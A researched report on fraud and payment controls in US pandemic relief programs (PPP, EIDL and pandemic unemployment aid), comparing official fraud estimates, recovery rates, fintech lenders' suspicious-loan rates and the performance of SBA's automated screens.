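The table shows how much of the business loan money had gone out by the time each check was reinstated. The August 2020 shares use SBA's totals for July 31.

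| Date | Change | Already approved or paid |
|---|---|---|
| August 2020 | EIDL: SBA restricts batch approval, and the software rechecks changed bank accounts | 45% of loan money, 81% of loans |
| December 2020 | PUA: Congress ends sole reliance on self-certified work history | Nine months of claims |
| January 2021 | PPP: SBA screens applications before the lender pays | 66% of money, 44% of loans |
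| March 2021 | PPP: SBA adds Do Not Pay | |
| April 2021 | EIDL: SBA adds tax records and Do Not Pay | |
| Mid-2021 | EIDL: SBA adds criminal history, completing the new process | 55% of money, 97% of loans |

The two EIDL percentages for mid-2021 differ so much because SBA later raised the loan limit, which let existing borrowers take more money. This gave SBA a second chance to check many of the people it had already approved. In PPP the gap is reversed because the largest loans went out first.

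SBA could change its own instructions to staff in a day. A PPP screen took about seven months to build after GAO recommended one in June 2020. Using tax records took longest because Congress had to change the law, and SBA then needed more than three months to start using them.

### Which checks could have been quick?

SBA could have kept several checks in 2020 without slowing payment much. Its system could have rejected PPP applications with no employee count, as it did before SBA turned that control off. A simple calculation would have caught loans that were too large for the number of employees. It was also easy to recheck a bank account after an applicant changed it, and the subcontractor added that step within days of the August briefing.

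Applying the disaster program's 21-day rule to PUA would not have delayed a claimant's first payment. States were short of staff to read the documents, but even a rule that only stopped payment to people who sent nothing would have made a false claim worth less.

Other checks run quickly but take a long time to set up. Do Not Pay existed before the pandemic, but SBA took about a year to link it to either PPP or EIDL. *Statement of Kenneth R. Dieffenbach* (2026), by the head of the Pandemic Response Accountability Committee, a group of federal inspectors general, describes a test on a random sample of paid applications from all three programs. The Social Security Administration took only days to check whether each Social Security number was real and matched the name and birth date, and whether the person was alive. But SBA had no legal right to use Social Security's records for this, and nobody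 could have arranged access in the week between the CARES Act and the first PPP loan.

Some checks would have been slow in 2020 under any rules. SBA's disaster office had about 3,500 employees and contractors at the end of March and had received about 5.5 million EIDL applications by April 15. If each worker had reviewed four applications an hour for eight hours a day, reviewing every application once would have taken 49 working days, and the Rule of Two would have doubled that. Most of the staff were not loan officers, so the real figure would have been much higher. SBA needed software to sort the applications, but it did not have to approve the ones the software did not flag without anyone reading them.

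Confirming a freelancer's earnings was even harder. States had no wage records for freelancers, so they could only ask for documents, which a fraudster could forge, or get tax records from the federal government.

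## How much was lost, and had anyone set an acceptable rate?

Official estimates of fraud in PPP and EIDL range from $36 billion to more than $200 billion. For unemployment insurance they range from about $60 billion to $135 billion, and GAO expects that nobody will ever know the true figure. Some of the uncertainty is unavoidable because successful fraud stays hidden, but much of it exists because the agencies counted different things. None of them appears to have decided beforehand how much fraud or error it would accept in return for speed.

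The Congressional Research Service's *Unemployment Insurance Fraud* uses GAO's distinction between measures, which count detected fraud, and estimates, which project a total from counts, assumptions and statistics. Measures are too low whenever some fraud goes undetected. Estimates are meant to include undetected fraud, but their accuracy depends on their assumptions.

### The inspector general's $200 billion

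In June 2023, SBA's inspector general published the largest estimate of potentially fraudulent payments, more than $200 billion, or about 17 percent of all PPP and EIDL money. EIDL accounted for $136 billion, or 33 percent of what the program paid out, and PPP for $64 billion, or 8 percent.

The office searched the loan records for 11 indicators of fraud, including SBA's own hold codes. It also ran a link analysis, which adds loans that share details with a suspect loan. For example, if a loan went to a company that did not exist, and the company's phone number appeared on nine other applications, those nine would also become suspect, even if nothing else about them looked wrong.

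Link analysis works well against organized fraud. Each of the 22 farms that applied for EIDL from one internet address would have looked more plausible on its own. But honest borrowers also share details. An accountant may file applications for 40 clients from one office, and a couple may run two businesses from the same house. If one of the accountant's clients invented a payroll, a link based on the internet address could cast suspicion on the other 39.

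A few wrong links do little harm when investigators are choosing which loans to look at. They matter more in a dollar estimate that counts every suspect loan as fraud. The estimate can also miss fraud, since the owner of a real shop who doubled the payroll on a forged tax form might not match any of the 11 indicators.

### SBA's $36 billion

SBA estimated $36 billion in likely fraud across PPP, EIDL and two smaller programs for restaurants and entertainment venues that began in 2021. That is about 3 percent of the $1.2 trillion the four programs paid out. To reach this figure, SBA started with more than $400 billion in applications, loans and grants that showed some sign of fraud, including applications it had never paid. Staff carried out more than 3.4 million manual reviews, some of flagged files and some of files chosen at random, and cleared many of the flags.

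Part of the $36 billion went to recipients whom SBA had reviewed and referred to its inspector general. The rest is a projection for files still under review, based on the results of earlier reviews. SBA had completed about nine-tenths of the 3.75 million reviews it expected to do. It projected 744,000 referrals of paid loans and grants, averaging roughly $48,000 each.

SBA also estimated that 86 percent of the fraud dated from the first nine months of the pandemic, and that the two programs launched in 2021 had fraud rates below 1 percent. The officials who published these figures had taken over in 2021, so they benefited from a low total and from dating most of the fraud to before their tenure. The inspector general had an interest in a high total, since the White House was asking Congress for at least $100 million to pay for the office's investigations.

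SBA objected that the inspector general had relied on flags that would not hold up on review. It said that more than 75 percent of the loans flagged with one common hold code would be cleared. If the same share of the whole $200 billion were cleared, about $50 billion would remain, close to SBA's own figure. Most of the gap therefore depends on whether SBA's reviewers cleared loans correctly.

The inspector general stood by its estimate. There is some reason to distrust cleared flags, because EIDL loan officers ignored some warnings in 2020 and fake documents could still fool reviewers in late 2021, as in the case of the $346,600 for a nonprofit.

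SBA also objected that borrowers had begun to repay most EIDL dollars, which thieves seldom do. This conflicts less than it seems with the inspector general's estimate, because honest borrowers could be repaying two-thirds of the money even if the other third had gone to people who repaid nothing. Repayment is evidence against fraud only for the suspect loans that are themselves being repaid. Even some of those may be fraudulent, because a real business that inflated its revenue to get a bigger loan has good reason to keep up the payments. The government may lose little on such a loan, but it would still count as fraud.

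The amount lost to fraud is probably between SBA's estimate of $36 billion and the inspector general's estimate of $200 billion. SBA counted only flagged loans that a reviewer then judged fraudulent, while some of the flagged loans in the inspector general's total must be legitimate. To narrow the range, someone would have to fully investigate a random sample of loans using outside records.

### What changed by 2026

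GAO later reported that SBA had referred more than 669,000 potentially fraudulent PPP and EIDL loans to its inspector general, fewer than the 744,000 referrals SBA had projected for all four programs. In September 2026, SBA tied $39 billion to its suspended borrowers, close to its estimate from three years earlier. According to CBS News' *Vance announces about 870,000 people suspected of defrauding COVID-era programs* (2026), the government has barred those borrowers from future federal loans.

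Yet SBA also referred more than $200 billion in suspected PPP and EIDL fraud to the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) in 2026, according to a joint statement in the Moorefield Examiner's *SBA Referral Leads IRS to Investigate Tax Liabilities* (2026). That total matches the estimate SBA's previous leaders had rejected. The agency seems to use a broader standard for referring loans than for suspending borrowers, but it calls both amounts "suspected" fraud.

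The IRS is looking into tax liabilities on potentially $100 billion of the loans. A tax case recovers only the tax on money the borrower should have declared. At the top personal rate of 37 percent, $100 billion would yield at most $37 billion before interest and penalties, and much less if the borrowers have spent the money.

### Three estimates for unemployment insurance

In December 2022, GAO first estimated pandemic unemployment fraud at more than $60 billion. It applied the low end of the Labor Department's 2021 fraud rate for ordinary benefits to all the unemployment money, including PUA. GAO urged caution about the result, which was likely too low because PUA had started with fewer checks than the ordinary program.

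RealClearPolicy's *Up To $135 Billion In Pandemic Unemployment Fraud* (2023) reports that in February 2023 the Labor Department's inspector general used a fraud rate of 8.57 percent to estimate losses of $76 billion. That estimate had the same weakness.

In September 2023 GAO raised its estimate to between $100 billion and $135 billion, or 11 to 15 percent of the benefits that all 53 states paid between April 2020 and May 2023. Unlike the earlier one, this estimate included evidence on PUA. GAO reviewed a sample of payments, matched them against other federal databases, and built a statistical model of claims and economic conditions. It also used imputation to fill gaps in the data with predicted values.

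An opinion article in RealClearPolicy used the new range to estimate the fraud rate in PUA. It assumed that PUA claimants received about $330 billion, including the weekly federal supplement, and that the other programs lost 8.57 percent of their money, or $49 billion. The remaining $51 billion to $86 billion would put fraud in PUA at 15 to 26 percent. This estimate is rough because the $330 billion depends on a guess that 45 percent of the supplement went to PUA claimants, and GAO did not publish a separate rate for PUA.

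The Labor Department told GAO that GAO's model "likely overestimates the level of fraud," according to Government Executive's *Pandemic unemployment fraud as high as $135B, watchdog says* (2023). Brent Parton, a senior department official, added that GAO had extrapolated from a small sample and had measured the risk of fraud rather than fraud itself, according to The Washington Times (2023).

GAO has a good answer on sample size, since the 95 percent confidence interval it gave widens as a sample shrinks. Parton's point about risk is harder to answer, because the interval accounts only for chance in which payments were sampled. If GAO's staff labeled some honest payments as fraud, the whole interval would be too high. GAO says it guarded against this with several data sources and validity checks, which should have reduced the mislabeling but could not have eliminated it.

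The Labor Department had no comparable estimate. In 2022 it reported $2.2 billion in likely fraud, but that number left out all four emergency programs, as GAO noted in *More Fraud Has Been Found in Federal COVID Funding* (2023). The test of Social Security numbers that Dieffenbach described gives a figure of $79 billion for that one warning sign across PPP, EIDL and unemployment insurance.

| Figure | Who produced it | What it covers | How | Share of money |
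|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over $200 billion | SBA's inspector general | PPP and EIDL | Warning signs in loan records, plus linked loans | 17% |
| $36 billion | SBA | PPP, EIDL and two smaller programs | Flags that survived manual review, plus a projection | 3% |
| Over $60 billion | GAO, 2022 | Unemployment insurance | Low end of the ordinary program's fraud rate | About 7% |
| $76 billion | Labor's inspector general | Unemployment insurance | A fraud rate applied to all payments | 8.57% |
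| $100–135 billion | GAO, 2023 | Unemployment insurance | Sampled payments, data matches and a model | 11–15% |
| $5.3 billion | States | Unemployment insurance | Fraud the states had identified by March 2023 | Under 1% |

### How often payments were wrong

The Labor Department measures errors in ordinary unemployment insurance more carefully than anyone measured fraud in the business loans. Trained investigators take samples of paid and denied claims and reconstruct each decision using information they have verified. The method is slow, but it finds errors that never raised a flag. It produced these improper payment rates:

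| Fiscal year | Improper payment rate | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 9.2% | $8.0 billion |
| 2021 | 18.9% | $78.1 billion |
| 2022 | 22.2% | $18.9 billion |

The amount fell in 2022 because the emergency programs had ended and states were paying far less, even though a larger share of what they paid was wrong. The 2020 rate is a poor guide to the early pandemic because the Department of Labor suspended the sampling at the end of March 2020, and data for one quarter of the following 12 months is missing. Overpayments in those 12 months also varied widely by state, from 4 percent of benefits in Hawaii to 47 percent in Virginia, according to the department's Office of Inspector General in *ETA and State Workforce Agencies Need to Do More* (2025).

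PUA was outside this system, and Labor did not publish a rate for it until August 2023, almost two years after the program closed. The 35.9 percent rate includes overpayments, at 17.0 percent of PUA money, and underpayments, at 1.5 percent. According to the think tank AEI's *Labor Department Report Finds Pandemic Unemployment Program Had a Staggering 36 Percent* (2023), reviewers could not tell whether the remaining 17.4 percent was paid correctly, often because the state had not collected or kept the documents.

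Those undocumented payments resulted directly from self-certification. The file of a real photographer who sent no proof of work because nobody asked for it looks the same as a thief's. If half of the undocumented payments went to people who did not qualify, PUA's overpayment rate would be about 26 percent instead of 17.

The figure is also an average over the life of the program. PUA made more than 60 percent of its payments in 2020, according to MeriTalk's *Fed Improper Payments Rose Slightly in 2023*, mostly before Congress required proof of work. The early rate was probably higher. AEI cites an audit by the Labor Department's inspector general in four states that found a combined rate of 42 percent for PUA and the weekly supplement in their first six months.

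Labor's inspector general estimated improper payments across all unemployment programs at $191 billion or more by multiplying a rate of 21.52 percent by total spending of $888 billion. Labor later published a higher rate for PUA, and RealClearPolicy used it to recalculate the total at around $240 billion. About half of that would be PUA money, including the supplements, and some of it would have gone to people who were entitled to it but could not prove it.

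### How much came back

A state cannot collect an overpayment until it has investigated the claim, ruled that the payment was wrong and notified the claimant, a process called establishing the overpayment. From April 2020 to September 2022, states established $36.9 billion in overpayments in PUA and the programs that paid extra weeks of benefits and a weekly supplement. Auditors hired by Labor's inspector general applied the measured error rates to the money paid and calculated that states should have established $118.1 billion. The other $81.2 billion had not reached the collection stage. Labor officials said that some of it was still under investigation because states had dealt with claims and appeals first.

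| Program | Established | Recovered | Waived | Recovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PUA | $15.3 billion | $1.4 billion | $1.3 billion | 10% |
| Extra weeks | $2.9 billion | $0.3 billion | $0.5 billion | 14% |
| Weekly supplement | $18.7 billion | $0.8 billion | $2.0 billion | 5% |

The recovery rate leaves out debts that states waived, which they could do if the claimant was not at fault and collecting the money would be unfair. For ordinary benefits, the Labor Department expects states to recover at least 68 percent, also leaving out waived debts.

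States had the least success recovering fraudulent payments. They recovered $145 million of the $3.6 billion they had established as fraudulent in the three programs, about 4 percent. GAO, which also counted ordinary benefits, found that $1.2 billion had been recovered through March 2023, about 1 percent of the fraud GAO estimates took place.

Pennsylvania was much more successful at recovering money it had overpaid by mistake. In July 2020 a contractor paid about $305 million in PUA and supplement money twice. The state recovered it by reducing people's later benefits and waived only $11 million. The recipients were real people the state could find, and many were still claiming benefits. A state that has paid a thief using a stolen name usually has nobody to collect from. Paying first and recovering the money later can therefore work for errors, and even for some people who exaggerated their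 claims, but it rarely works for identity theft.

Recovery was low partly because of the states' own choices. Texas suspended three of its main collection methods from March 30, 2020 to May 28, 2021, and two other audited states also paused some of theirs. Six of the ten audited states did not use all four collection methods that federal law required, and several said they had not updated their computer systems to do so. Some states also have "finality" laws, which prevent them from reopening a decision after a certain time. The auditors warn that these laws may make part of the money permanently unrecoverable.

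SBA reported in 2023 that the government had recovered $30 billion from the pandemic business programs. That figure and SBA's $36 billion in likely fraud do not cover the same money, because the $30 billion includes voluntary repayments by borrowers and returns from banks as well as seizures. Some of those borrowers may have done nothing wrong. SBA also refused to forgive $4.7 billion in PPP loans after finding that borrowers had been ineligible for the amount or had misused it. Those borrowers still owe the money, so it has not yet been recovered.

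Few cases lead to prosecution. By January 2023, Labor's inspector general had opened more than 198,000 complaints and investigations, which had led to about 1,240 indictments or initial charges. In the business programs, a nationwide effort from June to September 2026 brought cases against more than 160 defendants over about $245 million in intended losses, according to the U.S. Department of Justice. That is about 0.6 percent of the $39 billion SBA tied to suspended borrowers. Prosecution may deter fraud next time, but it will not recover much of this money.

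### Had anyone set a limit?

The 2020 programs had numerical goals for speed, such as deadlines for a first unemployment payment and for an EIDL advance. SBA and the Labor Department do not appear to have set any numerical limit on fraud or error before the money went out.

In 2015, GAO advised federal managers to assess a program's fraud risk and decide how much of it they would tolerate before designing the checks. In February 2023, GAO told Congress that the Department of Labor still had no antifraud strategy, and it was still recommending that the department assess fraud risk. Labor also did not set its usual core performance measures for the temporary programs, so the auditors had to use the 68 percent recovery target from ordinary unemployment benefits.

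The closest thing to an official limit is a 10 percent threshold in the Payment Integrity Information Act of 2019. The law sets six tests for federal programs at risk of improper payments, and each year an agency's inspector general reports on whether its programs pass. One test is whether the program reported an improper payment rate below 10 percent, and another is whether it published targets for reducing the rate and made progress.

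In fiscal year 2022, unemployment insurance met four of the six tests and PUA met two, according to the Department of Labor Office of Inspector General's *DOL FY 2022 Reporting Over Improper Payments*. In fiscal year 2023, they met five and three, according to the office's *DOL FY 2023 Reporting Over Improper Payments*.

Improper payments include much more than fraud, so people are mistaken when they take the threshold to mean that the government accepts 10 percent fraud. A program with almost no fraud could fail if its files were poor enough, and one with a 9 percent fraud rate could pass. The threshold also ignores a program's size. Unemployment insurance paid out $900 billion, so with an error rate just under 10 percent it would have passed despite nearly $90 billion in improper payments.

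Failing the test does not stop payments either. The agency has to send Congress an improvement plan, which makes sense for a permanent program that can do better the next year. PUA had closed long before Labor published the program's rate, so there was no program left to improve.

The government did estimate its expected losses on EIDL, because agencies that lend money must estimate for the federal budget how much they will not get back. Budget officials projected an EIDL default rate of over one third. One third of the $378 billion in loans is $126 billion, roughly the amount that the inspector general considers potentially fraudulent. The two amounts overlap because fraudulent borrowers usually default, but honest borrowers whose businesses close permanently also default.

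Officials could expect a third of the loans to default without accepting fraud on that scale. In a crisis, they might reasonably accept heavy losses on loans to real businesses but very few on loans to invented ones. The projection combined both kinds of loss in a single number, and because the budget already included such large losses, a great deal of fraud could occur before the program's costs looked wrong.

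An agency can act on a limit on errors only if it can measure its error rate while the program is still running. A random sample is enough to do that. If the true rate is around 10 percent, a sample of 1,000 paid claims will usually come within about two percentage points of it, whether the program has paid a million people or ten million. The Labor Department already had investigators who sampled claims for ordinary benefits, but it suspended their sampling in the spring of 2020 and did no sampling for PUA. As a result, nobody knew how many payments were wrong in the months when a warning would have been most useful.

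## Did faster and more automated lenders let through more fraud?

Online lenders, or fintechs, made about a third of PPP loans, and their loans were roughly three times as likely as other lenders' to show signs of fraud. Automation was probably not the main reason. Some highly automated lenders had very few suspicious loans, while one of the most careless online firms told its staff to spend less than 30 seconds on each file. Automation helped Black-owned businesses get loans that banks had not been giving them.

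PPP allows a fairly clean comparison of lenders because more than 5,000 of them offered the same loan under the same rules. No lender could compete on price or lose money on a default. Lenders differed mainly in who applied to them and how carefully they checked applications.

### Signs of fraud in the loan records

Griffin, Kruger and Mahajan (2021), in *Did FinTech Lenders Facilitate PPP Fraud?*, compared the SBA's public loan records with state business registers, postal addresses, census data and EIDL records. They classified online banks and nonbank lenders as fintechs and all others as traditional lenders. They used four main indicators of a suspicious loan, none of which proves fraud. The figures below come from their 2021 draft, and each covers only the loans to which its indicator could apply. The last column compares loans of similar size, location, industry and business type.

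| Indicator | What makes the loan suspicious | Rate at traditional lenders | Extra at fintechs, for similar loans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business register | The company is missing, had dissolved, or first registered after February 15, 2020 | About 4.3% | 2.8 points |
| Shared home address | Several businesses at one house got loans | 5.1% | 2.9 points |
| High pay | Pay per worker is over three times the local average for the industry | 10.2% | 9.4 points |
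| Mismatched jobs | The borrower claimed at least three more workers for an EIDL advance than for PPP | About 4.8% | 5.9 points |

The high-pay indicator works because a PPP loan equaled two and a half months of payroll. A $20,833 loan to a business with one worker implies a salary of $100,000, the most PPP would count per person. The jobs indicator works because EIDL advances paid $1,000 per worker, up to $10,000. Among fintech borrowers who also got an advance, 12.6 percent had claimed exactly nine more workers for EIDL than for PPP, compared with 0.5 percent at traditional lenders. Many of them had apparently claimed ten workers for EIDL to get the largest advance, but only one for PPP, where claiming ten would not have paid more.

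Griffin, Kruger and Mahajan (2023) report lower rates of suspicious loans in the published version than in the draft. The American Bankers Association, a trade group for banks with an interest in the comparison, quotes the published totals as about 1.4 million suspicious loans, or 12.3 percent of the total, worth $64.2 billion. Fintechs made 32.5 percent of all the loans and 60.9 percent of the suspicious ones, so about 23 percent of fintech loans were suspicious, compared with 7 percent at traditional lenders.

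Each indicator can have an innocent explanation. For example, a misspelled name can make a registered company seem unregistered. But honest mistakes should be scattered at random, and the indicators tended to appear on the same loans. The odds of mismatched job numbers were about 14 times higher for loans with implausibly high pay. Part of that link is arithmetic, since reporting too few workers to PPP triggers both indicators, but the two were still associated among loans with similar amounts and job counts.

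Griffin and colleagues also looked for patterns that only an invented payroll would explain. Someone making up a salary has good reason to pick exactly $100,000, whereas a real employer's figure was often higher because it could include insurance and retirement contributions. The share of suspicious loans jumped at exactly $100,000, and the jump was much larger at fintechs. In some counties, an industry received more loans than it had businesses in the census data. These excess loans made up 35.6 percent of fintech lending and 13.1 percent of traditional lending. Griffin's 2022 congressional testimony, *Testimony by Professor John M. Griffin*, describes one cluster of 938 loans for crop farming in downtown Chicago, each for $20,000.

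Griffin owns a firm that investigates financial fraud, so an independent check is useful. The watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO) identified the lenders behind 97 loans in alleged fraud schemes that prosecutors had charged. Seven fintechs and their partner banks made 48 of the 97 but only 13 percent of all PPP loans at the time, so their loans were about six and a half times as likely as others to end up in a fraud case. The sample is small, and prosecutors may have started with the crudest schemes, but the cases do not depend on Griffin's indicators.

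### Why speed is only part of the answer

Suspicious lending by fintechs was four times as high in 2021 as at the start of the program in April 2020. If haste had caused the fraud, it should have been worst in that first month, when businesses were desperate and lenders were overwhelmed. In the program's last month, about 25 percent of fintech loans were suspicious, even though SBA had begun screening applications by then. The fintechs with the highest rates of suspicious loans in 2020 made even more loans in 2021, and a larger share of them were suspicious.

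Rates of suspicious loans also varied widely among the fintechs. At ten large ones, more than a quarter of loans were suspicious, while Square and Intuit had some of the lowest rates of any lender. Griffin points out that both had many customers before the pandemic. A company that already handles a shop's card payments or bookkeeping can get a good idea of whether the shop exists without delaying the loan.

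Fraudsters also chose where to apply. Police in Florida recorded drug gang members discussing how to get loans through Blueacorn and Womply, according to a December 2022 staff report by the House Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis. The two fintechs took applications and passed them to lenders. Weak checks therefore attracted fraudulent applications as well as failing to catch them. Closing a lender with weak checks would have prevented less fraud than that lender let through, because some of its applicants would have tried another.

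### What automation did for Black-owned businesses

Howell, Kuchler and colleagues (2024), in *Lender Automation and Racial Disparities in Credit Access*, studied the automation of routine work, such as taking in applications and verifying payroll, rather than algorithms that predict who will default. They compared types of lender, from small banks, the least automated, to fintechs, the most automated. They used banks' spending on software to confirm that larger banks were generally more automated. They also followed a group of smaller banks that handed their PPP processing to a software company partway through the program. For most loans they predicted the owner's race from name and location, but the results were similar for borrowers who had stated their race.

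Black-owned businesses received 3.3 percent of small banks' loans, 6.2 percent of the four largest banks' loans and 26.5 percent of fintechs' loans. Fintechs made 17.4 percent of the loans in the study but 53.6 percent of the loans to Black-owned businesses.

The best evidence that automation raised the share of loans going to Black-owned businesses comes from banks that automated, because each bank's lending can be compared before and after the switch. Before it, 4.4 percent of their loans went to Black-owned businesses. Afterwards, the share rose by 6 percentage points relative to similar banks that had not switched, or by 4.3 points after adjusting for differences between borrowers.

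Much of the gain came from lower processing costs. Under the fee schedule Howell and colleagues describe, a lender earned 5 percent on a loan of up to $350,000. The median fintech loan in their study, $15,338, would have earned the lender about $770, compared with $15,000 for a $300,000 loan. A bank whose staff read every file had reason to process larger loans first, and Black-owned firms tended to ask for smaller ones. Fintechs could also serve neighborhoods without bank branches.

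Bias seems to explain some of the rest. Lendio, an online marketplace, sent about 280,000 completed applications to lenders more or less at random, and applicants could not choose where theirs went. Black-owned firms sent to fintechs were as likely as other firms to get a loan there. Those sent to a conventional lender were 3.9 percentage points less likely than other firms to get a loan from that lender, and 5.8 points more likely to get no PPP loan at all. Lenders took no credit risk in PPP, so fear of default cannot explain this gap. Automation also made a bigger difference in places with more anti-Black prejudice, which Howell and colleagues measured with data such as racist Google searches and tests of bias.

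One of the study's authors works for Ocrolus, a company that analyzes financial documents for lenders and supplied some of the data. But the main results are based on SBA loan records, and the Lendio data came from a different company.

### Do the two findings conflict?

Both studies can be right because they measured different things. Howell and colleagues looked for signs that fraud by borrowers explained the racial gap between lenders and found none. They also left out loans made after February 23, 2021, so they missed the months when suspicious lending was at its worst.

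Neither study shows what automation itself did to fraud. Griffin and colleagues compared types of lender, and fintechs differed from banks in their customers, regulators and experience as well as their software. A better test would apply Griffin's indicators to the small banks that automated, comparing their loans before and after the switch. If the share of suspicious loans stayed flat while lending to Black-owned firms rose, that would suggest the added access came without a higher rate of fraud.

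Until someone runs that test, the low rates at Square and Intuit are the best evidence that a lender can automate without letting in much fraud. But these are only two companies, and both already knew many of their customers. A new business with no record anywhere would still have been hard to check.

Excluding fintechs from PPP to reduce fraud would also have cut off a source of loans for many apparently legitimate businesses. About three-quarters of fintech loans showed none of the four signs of fraud. Exclusion would have stopped at most 61 percent of the suspicious loans, and fewer if fraudsters had moved to other lenders. It would also have removed the lenders that made more than half of the loans to Black-owned businesses, and the Lendio results suggest that some of those businesses would not have received a loan from anyone else.

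Lenders would also have had to be careful about rejecting applicants based on Griffin's indicators. Owners who work from home are more likely to share an address with another business, so a strict rule against shared addresses would affect very small firms most. Felony records, which Griffin uses as a supporting check, have a similar problem. Fintech borrowers were more than 3.4 times as likely to have one, but a record is weak evidence that a particular loan was fraudulent, and arrest and conviction rates differ by race for reasons other than honesty.

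### Paid to approve

Lenders had little reason to check applications because SBA fully guaranteed the loans and promised not to hold lenders responsible for borrowers' false certifications. The fee on each loan also encouraged them to approve applications. A lender earned $3,750 on a $75,000 loan to a café with a $30,000 monthly payroll, $7,500 if the owner falsely doubled the payroll, and nothing if it rejected the application. SBA could take back the fee if it later found fraud, but a borrower's ineligibility did not cancel the guarantee.

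A manager at Kabbage, a fintech that handled more than 310,000 PPP loans, told fraud reviewers that PPP differed from the company's normal lending because "the risk here is not ours – it is SBA's risk." Kabbage cut its risk and account review teams by about half between May and June 2020.

Blueacorn took in more than $1 billion in fees. According to the Select Subcommittee, it spent $8.6 million preventing fraud and $13.7 million verifying eligibility, while nearly $300 million went to its owners. Its reviewers handled 1.7 million loans, so it collected about $640 per loan and spent about $13 checking each one. Blueacorn had promised proprietary fraud detection tools but mostly used off-the-shelf software and contractors, some of whom had no training in spotting a fake driver's license. A reviewer who spent 30 seconds on each file would get through 120 an hour, 30 times the target SBA set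 for its own EIDL loan officers.

The lenders behind these companies were supposed to supervise them, but several told the Select Subcommittee that they spot-checked only a small share of files. One PPP lender went from about 200 loans a year to almost 500,000. It would take about 250 people, each reading 20 applications a day, to get through that many in five months, so a lender that small could hardly have checked them itself.

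The Cato Institute blames the federal loan guarantee more than the fintechs, and fairly argues that SBA did little oversight of its own. Blueacorn, founded in April 2020 to handle PPP loans, was too new to qualify for one itself but could help decide who got them. All lenders had the same guarantee, though, and many still checked applicants. Traditional banks had to answer to regulators and keep their customers, and some fintechs had reputations to protect. The guarantee made carelessness profitable, and companies without these reasons to be careful took advantage.

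Pressure from a partner could make up for the missing incentive. Celtic Bank closely monitored Bluevine, a fintech that saw a lot of fraud early on, and pushed it to add new software and manual review. Fraud then fell steeply. This is a single case, and Bluevine still reported some suspected fraud late, but it suggests that a lender could add checks during the program without leaving it.

### What happened to the companies

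Blueacorn's founders, the married couple Nathan Reis and Stephanie Hockridge, each received a ten-year sentence. In June 2025 a jury convicted Hockridge of conspiracy to commit wire fraud and acquitted her of four counts of wire fraud, as Banking Dive reported. She was sentenced that November. The Justice Department's *Co-Founder of Paycheck Protection Program Lender Service Provider Sentenced for $63M COVID-19* (2025) describes a personal service called "VIPPP", in which staff coached borrowers to lie and took a cut of the loans. Reis pleaded guilty in August 2025 and was sentenced in December (Justice Department, *Co-Founder of Paycheck Protection Program Lender Service Provider Sentenced for $65M COVID-19*, 2025). In May 2026 the Justice Department announced a court order to recover nearly $30 million that the couple had moved into trusts (*Nevada Trusts Ordered to Return Approximately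 $30 Million Transferred by Convicted Fraudsters*).

The case against Reis covered about 530 loans, or 0.03 percent of those Blueacorn reviewed. He and Hockridge went to prison for inventing documents and submitting applications they knew were false, which is much more clearly criminal than poor screening.

Civil cases have addressed weak checks more directly. The Justice Department alleged that Kabbage knowingly set low standards for its fraud checks, used inadequate automated tools and discouraged reviewers from asking borrowers for proof. Kabbage settled for up to $120 million, but it was bankrupt, so the government may collect much less. The government has also sued three former executives. According to the Justice Department's *United States Joins Lawsuit Against Former Executives of Kabbage Inc* (2024), Kabbage's errors inflated tens of thousands of loans, partly because it counted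 some employee taxes twice and ignored the $100,000 limit on pay. The department noted that no court had ruled on these allegations.

Womply and its chief executive agreed to pay $26 million to settle Federal Trade Commission (FTC) charges over the company's advertising. The FTC alleged that more than 60 percent of applications through Womply never led to funding. Womply had taken in over $2 billion in 2021. More cases may follow, since the government has roughly five years left to bring them, according to Winston & Strawn's *DOJ Continues False Claims Act Enforcement of PPP Loans Into 2026* (2026).

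## How well did the automated screens for business loans work?

SBA's automated screens blocked millions of duplicate and ineligible EIDL applications, but they were poor at telling fraudulent PPP borrowers from honest ones. SBA flagged 3.7 million PPP loans, and by June 2023 it had judged about 5 percent of them likely fraudulent. Borrowers with forged payroll records could pass because the software did not verify documents. Lenders and reviewers also cleared many correct flags without resolving the concerns they raised.

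### How the PPP screen worked

In PPP's 2021 round, lenders still decided whether to approve a borrower and asked SBA for a loan number. But SBA's software now ran its data matches and 19 rules on each application before the lender could pay out the loan. The rules covered matters such as criminal records and whether the business was operating on February 15, 2020.

When the software put a hold code on an application or sent an error message, the lender had to collect documents that resolved the problem before it could pay out the loan. Applications for second loans went through the same checks and also had to wait if the business's first loan had an unresolved hold code.

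SBA reported that the screen stopped 174,000 applications in 2021, worth $3.7 billion, or about $21,000 each. They made up about 2 percent of the applications lenders had approved in that round. SBA described them as potentially ineligible or fraudulent. It did not report how many came from honest owners who could not find the right documents in time, or how long other flagged applicants waited for a lender to clear them.

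The results depended heavily on which records the software searched. SBA used only the public lists for the first two months of its Do Not Pay checks and found 2,777 potentially ineligible applicants, according to SBA OIG's *SBA's Eligibility and Forgiveness Review of PPP Loans* (2024). Auditors then reran the 2021-round applications against the restricted lists on debarment and unpaid federal debt, which the law also required SBA to use, and found another 59,893 potentially ineligible loans, worth about $1.9 billion. By that count, SBA had found about 4 percent of the matches.

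### Forged papers

According to GAO, the Pandemic Response Accountability Committee concluded in January 2022 that the new screen would probably not have caught a typical PPP fraud. Forged documents were a main method in the cases courts had decided, and SBA had no check aimed at them. The software could test whether a business existed and whether its owner was on a list. An owner who was not on a list could invent ten employees for a real business, forge a matching tax form, and pass both tests.

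GAO examined ten fraud cases from after SBA put its checks in place. It chose them to show how fraud got through, so they don't show how common it was. In March 2021, one borrower was approved for about $73,000 using fake documents that overstated staff and payroll. The screen flagged the application because the business had formed too late to qualify. The lender certified that it had collected documents and that the borrower was eligible, and the loan went ahead. Neither the lender nor the software detected that the borrower was a convicted felon.

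A month later, a man serving a state prison sentence applied for two loans for a business that did not exist. He received about $41,000, and SBA forgave both loans.

The March case shows the drawback of letting lenders resolve flags. Spreading the work across more than 5,000 lenders made the screen fast enough to run before payment, but lenders earned fees for approving loans and had little reason to question a borrower's documents.

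SBA also did not collect some evidence that would have been easy to gather. It did not record the IP addresses that PPP applications came from, and in one criminal case four people had sent 16 applications from the same address. Nor did it track which applications lenders had turned down and why, so a rejected applicant could try a less careful lender that would not know about the rejection.

### Two million flags on loans already paid

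Beginning in August 2020, SBA ran its new checks on the 5.1 million loans from the first round. About 2 million of them, or 39 percent, had at least one alert. If SBA had used the same rules in April 2020 and sent every flagged loan to its own staff, 280 reviewers clearing 20 files a day each would have needed about 357 working days, well over a year. The 2020 borrowers already had their money, so a false positive delayed forgiveness of that loan or receipt of a second one.

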